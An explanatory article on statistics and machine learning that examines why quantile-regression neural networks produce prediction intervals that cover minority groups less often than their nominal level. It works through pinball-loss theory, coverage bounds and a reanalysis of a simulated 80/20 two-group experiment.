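# Why neural quantile regression intervals cover minority groups less often than they promise

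## What a prediction interval promises, on average and for a group

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain an unknown outcome with a stated probability. For example, a doctor who knows a patient's age, family history and symptoms might say that a drug has a 95% chance of lowering the patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The age, history and symptoms are the *features*, the fall in blood pressure is the *outcome*, and 95% is the interval's *nominal level*. Researchers write the nominal level as 1 − α, where α is the share of misses the user accepts. Work on neural networks often uses 90% intervals, for which α is 0.1.

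Neural networks can learn to output such ranges directly through quantile regression. On new cases, the share of ranges that contain the outcome is often below the nominal level, which statisticians call undercoverage. When most training examples come from one group, undercoverage tends to be worse for the smaller group. A user who checks only the overall rate can miss this difference.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

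The quantile at level τ is the value below which a share τ of outcomes falls. Suppose that, among patients with the same features, 5% see their blood pressure fall by less than 4 mmHg and 95% by less than 19 mmHg. The range from 4 to 19 then contains 90% of the outcomes. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) describe the obvious recipe for such an interval, which is to estimate the quantiles at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 for each value of the features and report the range between them. No finite sample gives exact estimates, but if one did, the result would be the oracle interval, which is wide where outcomes vary a lot and narrow where they vary little.

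Ordinary regression estimates an average by minimising squared errors. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that minimising a different loss gives quantiles instead. For a guess q and an outcome y, this pinball loss is τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the guess and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and the best guess is the median. At τ = 0.95 the loss per unit is nineteen times as large for an outcome above the guess as for one below it, so the best guess moves up to the 95th percentile.

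Suppose five deliveries take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 minutes, and τ = 0.75. The five losses add up to 67.5 for a guess of 30 minutes, 60 for 40, 62.5 for 50 and 75 for 100. Raising the guess by one minute reduces the loss by 0.75 for each delivery that took longer than the guess and increases it by 0.25 for each that took less. Between 30 and 40 minutes, two deliveries took longer and three took less, so each extra minute removes 1.50 from the total loss and adds 0.75. Past 40, one delivery took longer and four took less, so each extra minute removes 0.75 and adds 1.00. The total is therefore smallest at 40. It would still be smallest there if the slowest delivery had taken 1,000 minutes, because only the number of deliveries on each side of the guess matters.

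*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) gives the general version. The slope of the expected loss at a guess q is F(q) − τ, where F(q) is the probability that the outcome is at most q. The slope is zero where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

With features, the single guess becomes a function, such as a network with one output for each end of the interval, and training minimises the average loss over the training examples. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, the true conditional quantile minimises the expected loss among all functions. So the loss has the right target, and any failure for a minority must arise because the trained network differs from that target.

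### The interval score has the same target

Some researchers train with a different loss, the interval score, which evaluates both ends of the interval together. The score is the interval's width, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance to the nearer end if the outcome falls outside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 per unit of distance. The score dates back to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and is well known in epidemiology. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explained it for users of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses it to score epidemic forecasts.

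At a single level the interval score and the pinball loss are the same thing up to a constant. Write L and U for the two ends, and max(a, 0) for the larger of a and zero:

Pinball loss of L at level α/2 = (α/2)(y − L) + max(L − y, 0)

Pinball loss of U at level 1 − α/2 = (α/2)(U − y) + max(y − U, 0)

(2/α) × their sum = (U − L) + (2/α) max(L − y, 0) + (2/α) max(y − U, 0)

The last line is the interval score, because y cancels when one adds the first terms. Take an interval from 10 to 30 and an outcome of 33. The interval score is 20 + 20 × 3 = 80. The pinball losses are 0.05 × 23 = 1.15 and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, which add up to 4, and 20 × 4 is 80 again. (Bracher and colleagues have 1/α in place of 2/α only because their quantile score is twice the pinball loss.)

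A network that trains on one 90% interval has the same best solution under the pinball loss and the interval score, because the two differ only by a constant factor. Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues, in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, still recommend the interval score as better suited to centred intervals. Their scheme trains many levels at once, so the factor 2/α varies and gives more weight to the wide, high-probability intervals. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, average over levels in the same way when they use the interval score. The weighting may change how a network with limited data behaves, but the target is still the true quantile at every level.

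### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is the rate at which intervals contain the outcome, and this rate depends on which cases one counts. Let X be the features of a new case, Y its outcome and C(X) its interval.

- **Average coverage** is P(Y in C(X)), the rate over all new cases. Most papers call it marginal coverage.
- **Group coverage** is P(Y in C(X) | A = a), the rate among new cases that belong to group a.
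- **Conditional coverage** is P(Y in C(X) | X = x), the rate among cases with exactly the features x.

Papers differ in what they average coverage over. Bai and colleagues hold the trained model fixed and average only over new cases. The guarantees of conformal calibration, a method that adjusts intervals on held-out data, also average over the random draw of the data used to build the interval.

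An interval with 90% conditional coverage everywhere also has 90% coverage in every group and on average. But an interval with 90% coverage on average can fall far short of 90% in some groups. Chung and colleagues point out that even a forecast that ignores the features can be right on average. Suppose everyone's outcomes are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for 80% of cases and 3 for the other 20%. The fixed interval from −2.37 to 2.37 covers 90% of all cases, but 98% of the majority and only 57% of the minority.

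The strictest standard is conditional coverage, which requires the promised coverage at every combination of feature values. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier result that a method guaranteeing this for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous feature. Conditional coverage is also hard to check, because an exact combination of continuous features rarely occurs twice. Group coverage is a workable compromise between average and conditional coverage. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) argues for equal coverage across groups, using the example of a college that predicts applicants' grades. If the model's predictions are more uncertain for one group, that group's intervals should be wider so that the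 admissions office can see the uncertainty, which intervals that are too narrow would hide.

Their examples are mostly social groups, but a minority in the statistical sense can be any smaller set of cases, such as a rare machine setting or an uncommon stage of a disease. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited interval forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers whose average coverage was on target. For patients with high genetic risk or severe disease, coverage fell 6.1 percentage points short on average. Groups defined by sex, age, education and race averaged no shortfall, though coverage for patients of 80 and over was about 5 points short. The forecasts didn't come from networks trained with pinball loss, so the audit is better evidence of which groups can be under-covered than of why such networks under-cover them.

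### How little an average says about a small group

If a minority makes up a share π of the population, average coverage is π × (minority coverage) + (1 − π) × (majority coverage). With a 20% minority, average coverage is 90% when the majority has 95.5% coverage and the minority has 68%, since 0.8 × 95.5 + 0.2 × 68 = 90. It is also 90% when the majority has 100% coverage and the minority has 50%. Because there are four majority cases for each minority case, each point of majority coverage above 90% lets minority coverage fall four points below 90% without changing the average.

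The limit follows from the fact that the majority's coverage cannot exceed 100%. All the misses, a share α of the population, might then fall on the minority, whose own miss rate would be α/π. Its coverage is therefore at least 1 − α/π, and its shortfall against the nominal level is at most

(1 − α) − (1 − α/π) = α(1 − π)/π.

Zhong and colleagues state the same bound for their subgroups. For a 90% average it gives:

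| Minority share π | Largest possible shortfall | Lowest possible minority coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 80% |
| 30% | 23 points | 67% |
| 20% | 40 points | 50% |
| 10% | 90 points | 0% |

At π = 10%, the interval may miss the outcome for everyone in the minority while average coverage is still 90%. Below 10%, the formula gives a shortfall of more than 90 points, which is impossible, so the limit is zero coverage. Barber and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor's 95% statements could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for the rest. By the same arithmetic, this can happen only if those patients make up at most 5% of the clinic.

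The bound also gives the average coverage needed to protect a small group. Barber and colleagues prove that if the average miss rate is at most α × δ, then every group with a population share of at least δ has a miss rate of at most α. Guaranteeing 95% coverage this way for every group that makes up 10% or more of the population requires 99.5% intervals for everybody. Barber and colleagues reject this approach because such intervals are extremely wide. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for a 20% minority requires 98% intervals.

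This arithmetic only gives the size of the coverage gap that an average permits. The actual gap has to be measured, and the arithmetic doesn't account for why the misses should fall on the minority.

### Where the average is right, and where it is not

The claim that intervals are "right on average" can mean different things, and an interval can satisfy one meaning but not another.

On the training data, quantile regression gets average coverage almost right by construction. Koenker shows that for a linear model with an intercept and p parameters, if N of the n training outcomes lie strictly below the fit, then the target level τ lies between N/n and (N + p)/n. With 1,000 examples and 10 parameters, the share of training outcomes below the fitted 95% quantile is within one percentage point of 95%, even if the fit is far from the true quantile. If group membership is one of the features, the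 same counting argument applies within each group, so even the minority's training coverage can look fine. The argument does not apply to test coverage, the rate on cases not used in the fit. When Feldman and colleagues trained networks on simulated data with a majority and a minority, coverage was far lower on the test data than on the training data.

Conformal calibration widens or narrows the fitted intervals so that average coverage reaches the nominal level on test data as well. On nine real datasets, Feldman and colleagues' plain networks covered between 82.4% and 89.9% of test cases before calibration and between 89.8% and 90.4% after it. But the guarantee applies only to the average, so, as they note, intervals can meet it while undercovering the minority and overcovering the majority.

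The true quantiles minimize the quantile loss averaged over every case that could occur, and the interval between them has the right coverage overall, in each group, and at each value of the features. These quantiles are the target of training, but a network trained on a few thousand examples may not be close to them.

None of the three guarantees holds for an uncorrected network on new data. In Feldman and colleagues' two-group simulation, where the minority made up 20% of cases, such networks covered only about 77% of all test cases against a nominal 90%. Average coverage that low doesn't guarantee the minority any coverage at all, because the 23 misses in every 100 cases could include all 20 minority cases.

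## A simulation with an 80% majority and a 20% minority

The 77% figure comes from a simulation in which Feldman and colleagues trained neural networks on two groups of unequal size. They generated the data from a formula, so they could calculate the correct interval for every case and compare it with the networks' intervals. Real datasets don't allow this check, because nobody knows the true quantiles.

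### The data

Each case has 50 features. The first is the group label, which is 0 for the majority (80% of cases) and 1 for the minority (20%). The other 49 are random numbers between 0 and 5, with every value equally likely. The outcome Y follows one of two formulas:

Majority: Y = 0.03 × (β·X) × ε₁

Minority: Y = 0.03 × (γ·X) × ε₁ + λ × ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. β and γ are each a list of 50 random positive weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and β·X is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in β. The number λ sets the amount of extra noise in the minority's outcomes. Feldman and colleagues tried λ = 3 and λ = 10.

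Outcomes centre on zero for every case in both groups, and the features affect only how widely they spread. The weights average about 0.12 and the features 2.5, so β·X is about 15 for a typical majority case, and the standard deviation of the outcome is about 0.03 × 15 = 0.45. For nine in ten majority cases, the standard deviation lies between roughly 0.38 and 0.52. For the minority, the λ term is much larger than the rest, so the standard deviation hardly varies from case to case. It is √(0.45² + 3²), or about 3.03, at λ = 3 and about 10.01 at λ = 10. The minority's standard deviation is therefore about 7 times the majority's at λ = 3 and 22 times at λ = 10.

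The central 90% of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The oracle interval is therefore about 1.5 wide for the majority, 10 for the minority at λ = 3, and 33 for the minority at λ = 10. Because β and γ are random, these are typical values, but another draw of the weights would change the majority's width by only about 3%.

Anyone who knew the structure of this problem could solve it easily by ignoring the 49 ordinary features, taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training outcomes in each group, and reporting those two numbers for everyone in the group. With about 1,000 minority examples, this interval would usually cover between 88% and 92% of new minority cases, so the training data contain enough minority cases to produce an accurate interval. The task is hard for a network because it starts with 50 features that might all matter and has to learn from the same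 noisy sample that 49 of them barely do.

### The network and its training

The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. It takes 51 inputs, the 50 features and the quantile level τ, and outputs the estimated quantile at that level, so each interval takes two evaluations. It has roughly 7,500 weights, more than the number of training examples.

Before training, Feldman and colleagues rescaled the features and outcomes to have mean zero and variance one across both groups combined. They trained with the Adam optimiser on batches of 1,024 cases, about 200 of them from the minority. Training ran for up to 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) but ended early if the loss on a separate validation set had not improved for 200 epochs. They then kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The validation set contained both groups, so their combined loss determined when training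 stopped.

Feldman and colleagues describe the split of the 7,000 cases in two ways. The main text gives 5,040 training, 560 validation and 1,400 test cases, while the appendix gives shares of 64%, 16% and 20%, which would be 4,480, 1,120 and 1,400. The minority would have about 1,010 training cases under the first split and about 900 under the second, with only about 110 and 220 validation cases, respectively. The discrepancy is too small to change how one reads the results, but anyone reproducing them has to choose one of the two splits.

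They repeated the experiment 30 times and report the averages. Each repeat splits the same 7,000 cases differently, so the standard errors (about 0.25 percentage points for coverage with the pinball loss and 0.45 with the interval score) reflect variation from the split and from training, but not from drawing that particular dataset. Because the dataset contains only about 1,400 minority cases, chance could move a coverage of 66% by one or two percentage points, which is much less than the gap between the groups.

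### Both groups fall short, the minority by more

The nominal level is 90% throughout. The last column is the average over all test cases, calculated here as 0.8 times the majority figure plus 0.2 times the minority figure.

| Loss | Minority noise | Majority coverage | Minority coverage | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | λ = 3 | 79.6% | 66.3% | 77.0% |
| Pinball | λ = 10 | 81.1% | 68.7% | 78.6% |
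| Interval score | λ = 3 | 84.4% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| Interval score | λ = 10 | 86.0% | 74.1% | 83.6% |

The minority's coverage is 12 or 13 points below the majority's in every row. But the majority's coverage is also well below 90%, and because the majority is four times as large, it accounts for most of the average shortfall. In the first row, the average is 13 points too low, and the majority contributes about 8 of those points. The networks are therefore overconfident about both groups, though more so about the minority, rather than accurate for the majority and overconfident only about the minority.

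Coverage is about 5 or 6 points higher with the interval score than with the pinball loss. The two losses are equivalent for a single 90% interval, so the improvement probably comes from training on all quantile levels instead of only two. Feldman and colleagues didn't train networks with the pinball loss on all levels, which would settle the question.

They also plotted coverage after every epoch for a pinball network at low minority noise. Training coverage exceeded test coverage by a growing margin as training went on, which is the usual sign of overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training sample that don't recur in new data. Early stopping didn't prevent it. At the epoch with the lowest validation loss, the gap was already large, and test coverage was 80% for the majority and 68% for the minority.

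Early stopping might not help much here, for two reasons. First, the loss adds up distances while coverage counts misses, so the epoch with the lowest loss need not have the best coverage. Second, the validation loss is computed over both groups together, so the best epoch for the combined data may be too late for one group, even though the noisier minority contributes more than its 20% share to the loss. Feldman and colleagues didn't report separate stopping points for the groups, so it's unclear how much the second reason matters. With the extra penalty they propose, the same network could train for longer before it overfitted.

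### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

An interval can miss too often because it is too narrow, or because it is wide enough but in the wrong place. Feldman and colleagues report the average width of the fitted intervals in each group, and comparing these widths with the oracle widths roughly separates the two causes.

At λ = 3, the pinball network's majority intervals were 1.59 wide on average, slightly wider than the oracle's 1.5. An interval of that width centred on zero would extend 1.77 majority standard deviations to each side and cover about 92% of majority outcomes, but the network's intervals covered 79.6%. Its minority intervals were 6.45 wide, about two thirds of the oracle's 10. Centred on zero, they would extend 1.06 minority standard deviations to each side and cover about 71% of minority outcomes, but the network's intervals covered 66.3%.

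The same calculation for all four experiments gives:

| Loss, minority noise | Group | Oracle width | Fitted width | Coverage if centred | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, λ = 3 | Majority | 1.48 | 1.59 | 92% | 79.6% |
| | Minority | 9.98 | 6.45 | 71% | 66.3% |
| Pinball, λ = 10 | Majority | 1.48 | 1.88 | 96% | 81.1% |
| | Minority | 32.9 | 22.05 | 73% | 68.7% |
| Interval score, λ = 3 | Majority | 1.48 | 1.73 | 95% | 84.4% |
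| | Minority | 9.98 | 7.46 | 78% | 72.8% |
| Interval score, λ = 10 | Majority | 1.48 | 2.22 | 99% | 86.0% |
| | Minority | 32.9 | 24.99 | 79% | 74.1% |

The majority's intervals are wide enough in every experiment, and 50% wider than necessary in the last, yet they still miss 14% to 20% of outcomes. The majority's shortfall must therefore come from intervals that are off-centre or uneven in width, too wide for some cases and too narrow for others. For the minority, the shortfall in the first experiment is nearly 24 points. About 19 of those points disappear if one replaces the fitted width with the oracle width and keeps everything centred, and the other 5 or so come from placement and unevenness. The minority's shortfall splits in much the same way in the other three experiments.

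The calculation assumes that all of a group's intervals have the same width and are centred exactly on zero, and that every majority case has a standard deviation of 0.45. Real fitted intervals vary from case to case and from one repeat to the next. But the "if centred" figures are close to the highest coverage that intervals of that average width could achieve. For a bell-shaped distribution, a centred interval covers at least as much as any other interval of the same width. Each extra bit of width also adds less coverage than the one before, so a mixture of narrow and wide intervals covers less than equal intervals with the same average width. The calculation can't separate bad placement from uneven width, because Feldman and colleagues report only averages.

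One can still estimate how large the placement errors would have to be if they were the whole explanation. If the interval widths are constant and the centres are normally distributed around zero, the centres would need a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the majority and 1.4 for the minority to produce the coverage in the first experiment. The majority's errors would then be almost as large as the natural spread of its outcomes (0.45), while the minority's would be about half of its spread (3.03). An error of a given size reduces coverage more for the group with the narrower spread, so the minority can have larger placement errors and lose less coverage to them.

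The minority's noise also seems to widen the majority's intervals. The formula for the majority is the same at λ = 3 and λ = 10, yet its fitted intervals widen from 1.59 to 1.88 with the pinball loss and from 1.73 to 2.22 with the interval score. A likely reason is that all outcomes are rescaled together, so a noisier minority compresses the majority's outcomes. The standard deviation of all outcomes is about 1.4 at λ = 3 and 4.5 at λ = 10, which leaves the majority's rescaled outcomes with a standard deviation of about 0.32 and 0.10, respectively. At λ = 10, the network therefore has to place both ends of the majority's intervals within a very small range.

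### The minority is always both rare and noisy

The simulation shows that an ordinary quantile network can badly undercover a minority even when the group label is one of its features. In every experiment, the minority makes up 20% of the data and its outcomes are far more dispersed than the majority's, so the simulation doesn't show whether the undercoverage comes from the minority's small share, its greater dispersion, or both.

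Comparing the two noise levels is a weak test of how dispersion affects coverage. Raising λ from 3 to 10 more than triples the minority's standard deviation, and minority coverage rises slightly, from 66.3% to 68.7%. But the minority's task hardly changes because of the rescaling. Its outcomes have a standard deviation of 2.1 on the training scale at λ = 3 and 2.2 at λ = 10. The comparison suggests that once a group is much noisier than the rest, making it noisier still does little extra harm. It doesn't show what coverage would be for a minority with the same dispersion as the majority.

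Dispersion may not lower coverage by itself. If the minority had its own network and its own rescaling, doubling all its outcomes would double the fitted quantiles too, and coverage would stay the same. So if dispersion lowers the minority's coverage, it must do so because the two groups share a network. The shared network may partly blend the groups, which would make the intervals too narrow for the minority, whose outcomes vary more, and too wide for the majority. The fitted widths have that pattern, but overfitting to a small group could also make its intervals too narrow, and the reported numbers aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

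A simple test could separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of its dispersion. Setting λ to zero would give both groups about the same dispersion, and changing the 0.8 in the formula would change the minority's share. Feldman and colleagues published their code, so these experiments would take little work. Yet nobody seems to have published a simulation that trains a network with the pinball loss and varies only a group's share, or an independent replication of the original two-group experiment.

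Some later work comes close. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) varies the share of one group in synthetic data, and the problem gets worse for that group as its share shrinks. But the task is to predict a category, such as whether a patient received proper treatment, and the method uses conformal calibration. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) also finds that minority coverage falls as the minority's share shrinks, across four real datasets. In one of them, which records whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, the majority class is 3.26 times as large as the minority and has coverage 8.1 points above the 90% target. The minority's coverage is then 90 − 3.26 × 8.1, or 63.6%. This is close to the figures for the simulated minority, but for a different reason. The models are random forests that share one calibrated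 threshold, so average coverage meets the target by design, and coverage above the target in the majority means coverage below it in the minority. In the simulation, the majority's coverage is not above the target. The four datasets also differ in much more than the size of the minority.

In *Adjusting Regression Models for Conditional Uncertainty Calibration*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2024) simulate a subgroup that is rare but no noisier than the rest of the population. The single feature is spread evenly between −1.5 and 2.5, and the subgroup is the 5% of cases where it lies between 2 and 2.2. Outcomes centre on 0 in the subgroup and on 2 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. They fit a straight line to 2,000 cases and calibrate the intervals on 1,000 more. In the middle of the subgroup, the line predicts about 1.7 when the true mean is 0, and by the formula the calibrated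 interval would cover only about half of the subgroup's outcomes. So a group doesn't have to be noisier to be undercovered. But a network can dip over a narrow range of values, which a straight line can't do however much data it gets. The example is therefore more relevant to models that are too rigid than to the kind of overfitting in the two-group simulation.

Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, look at regions where data are sparse instead of at labelled groups. They report that an overfitted quantile network undercovers in these regions even after calibration has corrected the average coverage. This is the closest evidence that scarcity is enough to cause undercoverage in a network. They also point out that scarcity and dispersion need not go together, since a poorly represented demographic group in a medical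 study could have a narrower range of outcomes than a well-represented one. The two-group simulation does not test that combination.

In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) draw 5,000 cases from a bell-shaped distribution of features, so cases far from the centre are rare, and test at increasing distances from the centre. They repeat this on 100 simulated datasets with one feature and 100 more with 2, 3 or 20 features. Quantile regression intervals fall far short of their promised coverage where data are sparse. But the main models are tree ensembles and additive models, and the noise also depends on the features, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity either.

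Zhong and colleagues separate the two causes in their Alzheimer's forecasts, but only for the calibration step. If a group is calibrated separately on n patients, with the largest error among them as the margin, a new patient's chance of coverage is n/(n + 1). Nine patients give 90% even if the nominal level is 95%, and the shortfall disappears as the group grows. With a single margin for everyone, the problem is instead the size of a group's errors. Among groups with plenty of patients, those with heavier tails of error than the population had lower coverage (a correlation of −0.83 over 90 groups), and more data would not help them. This second result doesn't carry over directly to a quantile network, because a network that has the group label as a feature can give the noisy group wider intervals, while a common margin cannot. In the two-group simulation at λ = 3, the network made the minority's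 intervals about four times as wide as the majority's, when they should have been nearly seven times as wide.

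## What the loss would teach with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the pinball loss would have produced intervals of the right width for both groups in the simulation, whether the minority made up 20% or 0.02% of cases.

This follows from how the expected loss adds up:

Expected loss = 0.8 × (majority's expected loss) + 0.2 × (minority's expected loss)

A flexible model can change its output for the minority without changing its output for the majority, so it can minimise each group's loss separately. Multiplying the minority's loss by 0.2, or by 0.0002, makes the curve shallower but doesn't move its lowest point, which is at the minority's true quantile. The same argument applies within a group to every combination of features. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, note that the true conditional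 quantile is also the only minimiser, apart from differences on cases with probability zero.

Under mild conditions, a model's typical distance from the true quantile is at most a constant times the square root of its excess loss, which is its expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. This bound is looser for smaller groups. The total excess loss is the share-weighted average of the groups' excess losses, none of which is negative. So a group with share π can have an excess loss of up to 1/π times the total. That is 5 times the total for a 20% minority and 100 times for a 1% minority, which raises the bound on quantile error by factors of about 2.2 and 10. Even so, a small group's error goes to zero as the total excess loss does.

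Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen (2020), in *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks*, prove that networks of a suitable size, fitted with the pinball loss, approach the true quantile as the data grows, at the best rate any method could achieve for broad classes of functions. The proof assumes that enough outcomes fall near the true quantile, because otherwise the loss is almost flat there. It also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest training loss for its size, which real training may not do. According to *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* (2025), the pinball loss produces conditional coverage if the model can be any function and there is enough data. Under those conditions, imbalance alone causes no undercoverage.

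### Why training coverage looks right in each group

Koenker's counting argument shows that even a rigid model has nearly the right training coverage in each group if the group label has its own coefficient. Suppose a linear model fits the 95% quantile, and 930 of 1,000 minority outcomes are below the fit and 70 above it. Increasing the label's coefficient by a small amount h raises the fit for the minority only. This lowers the loss by 0.95h on each of the 70 outcomes above and raises it by 0.05h on each of the 930 below, a net reduction of 66.5h − 46.5h = 20h, so the original fit did not minimize the loss. The two changes cancel only with 950 outcomes below and 50 above. The majority's outcomes don't enter the calculation, so the result doesn't depend on the minority's share of the data.

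Jung, Noarov and colleagues proved this formally in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022). Adding one adjustable constant per group to any model, however poor, and choosing the constants that minimise the expected pinball loss gives every group exactly the target coverage, even if the groups overlap. They apply the result to the sizes of a model's errors instead of to raw outcomes, but the reasoning is the same.

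Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, derives the condition for any model that is a weighted sum of d numbers computed from the features. Let φ(xᵢ) be the list of those numbers for training case i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the outcome is at or below the fitted quantile and 0 if it is above. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

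Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) × (cᵢ − τ) ≈ 0

for each entry of the list separately. An entry that is 1 for everybody gives the right share over the whole training set. An entry that is 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority gives the right share in the minority, and by subtraction in the majority. An entry for age gives much less. It makes coverage errors uncorrelated with age across the training set, but coverage can still be wrong at any particular age.

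The sum is only approximately zero because some outcomes lie exactly on the fitted quantile, where the loss has a kink. If no two outcomes are tied, there are at most d such cases. In a group with m training cases, the share at or below the fit is between τ and τ + d/m. A model with only an intercept and a group label has d = 2, so the error is at most 0.2 points for the simulation's roughly 1,010 minority training cases. A linear model on all 50 features has 51 coefficients, so the error could reach 5 points at each end of the interval. The error always makes training coverage look better, because outcomes on the boundary count as covered.

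Training coverage near 90% in each group shows that the model can treat the groups differently and that the fit has converged. But the fit would reach this coverage on any training sample, even one whose features are pure noise, because it has already adjusted to the outcomes being counted. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, fitted a correctly specified linear model for the 90% quantile to 300 simulated cases. With 90 features, more than 20% of new outcomes were above the fit, although fitting keeps that share at or below 10% on the training data.

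Test coverage does approach training coverage as data accumulate. Duchi proves that, when the model has one constant per group, a group's shortfall on new cases is at most of the order of

√(α × d × log n / (n × π))

where n is the number of training cases. The product n × π is the expected number of training cases in the group, so up to the logarithm a 20% minority of 5,000 cases is as well placed as a 1% minority of 100,000. This version of the bound has an unspecified constant. An earlier version in the same work has explicit constants, but they are very loose. For two groups and a 20% minority, that version would need nearly five million cases to guarantee a shortfall below 5 points, while simply taking each group's percentiles from the simulation's 5,000 or so training cases would usually get within 2 points.

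An experiment by Jung and colleagues better shows what happens with a few constants and plenty of data. They simulated 20 overlapping groups with different amounts of noise and used 15,000 cases to set thresholds for a 90% target. A single threshold for everyone undercovered the noisiest groups and overcovered the quietest. With one constant per group, coverage on new cases was almost exactly 90% in every group.

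### How far the condition reaches into a network

The output of a network is usually a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer, plus a constant. With the earlier layers fixed, those units are the list φ(x), and the condition applies to the last layer's weights. So training coverage is right for the minority if some weighted sum of the hidden units equals 1 for every minority case and 0 for every majority case. Giving the network the group label as an input makes such a sum possible, but connecting the label directly to the output guarantees that one exists.

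The coverage guarantee is only approximate when no weighted sum matches the label exactly. If the best weighted sum differs from the label by r on average, the minority's training coverage at the 95% quantile can be wrong by up to 0.95 × r/π, where π is the minority's share of the training data. An average difference of 0.01 allows an error of up to 4.75 percentage points for a 20% minority and 19 points for a 5% minority.

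Real training weakens the condition in several other ways:

- Early stopping can leave the last layer short of its minimum.
- The earlier layers also adjust to the outcomes, so the number of cases exactly on the fit could exceed the number of last-layer weights.
- Some networks, including those in the two-group simulation, receive τ as an input and use the same last layer for both ends of the interval. The condition then applies to the two ends added together. If 8% of outcomes are below the lower end and 92% below the upper end, the errors of +3 and −3 points cancel, but coverage is 84%. The network can rule this out only if its hidden units also separate the two levels.

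Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds its own coverage error. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) proves that this error equals the slope of the penalty in the direction that corresponds to the group, divided by the group's share of cases. Suppose a model for the 95% quantile has a constant b for everybody and an extra amount m for the minority, which makes up 20% of cases. Outcomes are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority. Without a penalty, b is 1.64 and m is 3.29. Adding a penalty of λ × m² to the loss, with λ = 0.0024, raises b to 1.78 and lowers m to 2.06. The fitted quantile is then above 90% of minority outcomes and 96.25% of majority outcomes. An interval with both ends fitted this way covers 80% of the minority, 92.5% of the majority and 90% of all cases.

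More data wouldn't help as long as λ stayed the same. If the minority's share were 10% instead of 20%, the same λ would lower its coverage by 8 points at each end instead of 5. Imbalance does harm here even with unlimited data, but the harm depends on both a penalty and a minority whose outcomes are more dispersed.

### A model that cannot tell the groups apart

The other large-sample failure occurs when the model has no information about the group. Keep the standard deviations of 1 and 3 and the 20% minority, but let the model produce only one interval for everybody. By symmetry it runs from −h to h, and the pinball loss sets h so that 90% of the combined population is inside:

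0.8 × P(|Z| ≤ h) + 0.2 × P(|Z| ≤ h/3) = 0.9

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and dividing by 3 expresses h in the minority's standard deviations. The solution, h ≈ 2.37, is the half-width of the fixed interval in the earlier example of a forecast that ignores the features. With separate intervals, the half-widths would be 1.64 and 4.93. Repeating the calculation for other shares gives:

| Minority share | Shared half-width | Majority coverage | Minority coverage |
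|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.85 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 20% | 2.37 | 98% | 57% |
| 10% | 1.93 | 95% | 48% |
| 1% | 1.67 | 90.5% | 42% |

The smaller the minority, the closer the shared interval is to the one the majority would get on its own. The minority's share of the population matters only because the groups differ. If both had the same distribution of outcomes, one interval would suit both at any share, and if the minority's outcomes were less spread out than the majority's, the interval would cover them more often than promised.

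Few real models are completely blind to a group, because other features often carry information about it. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernandez-Val (2006), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, studied what linear quantile regression estimates when the true quantiles are not linear. Their formula for omitting a variable shows that the remaining features pick up the part of its effect that they can predict. A model without the group label could therefore recover some of the difference in interval width between groups from features that correlate with the label.

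### How the loss trades one group against another

When a model can't fit every group, the loss determines how it divides the errors. The slope of the expected loss at a guess q, F(q) − τ, is also the coverage error at that guess. Let e be the distance between the fitted and the true quantile, and let f be the density of outcomes at the true quantile, meaning the share of outcomes per unit of distance there. For small e,

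Coverage error ≈ f × e

Excess loss ≈ f × e² / 2

The second line comes from adding up the slope f × u as u goes from 0 to e.

If outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the quiet group and 3 in the noisy group, the densities at their 95% quantiles are about 0.103 and 0.034. A fit that is 0.3 too low for both groups then lowers coverage at that end by about 3 percentage points in the quiet group and 1 in the noisy group. The noisy group's fit would have to be 0.9 too low to lose 3 points, and its excess loss would then be about 0.014, compared with 0.0046 in the quiet group for the same drop in coverage.

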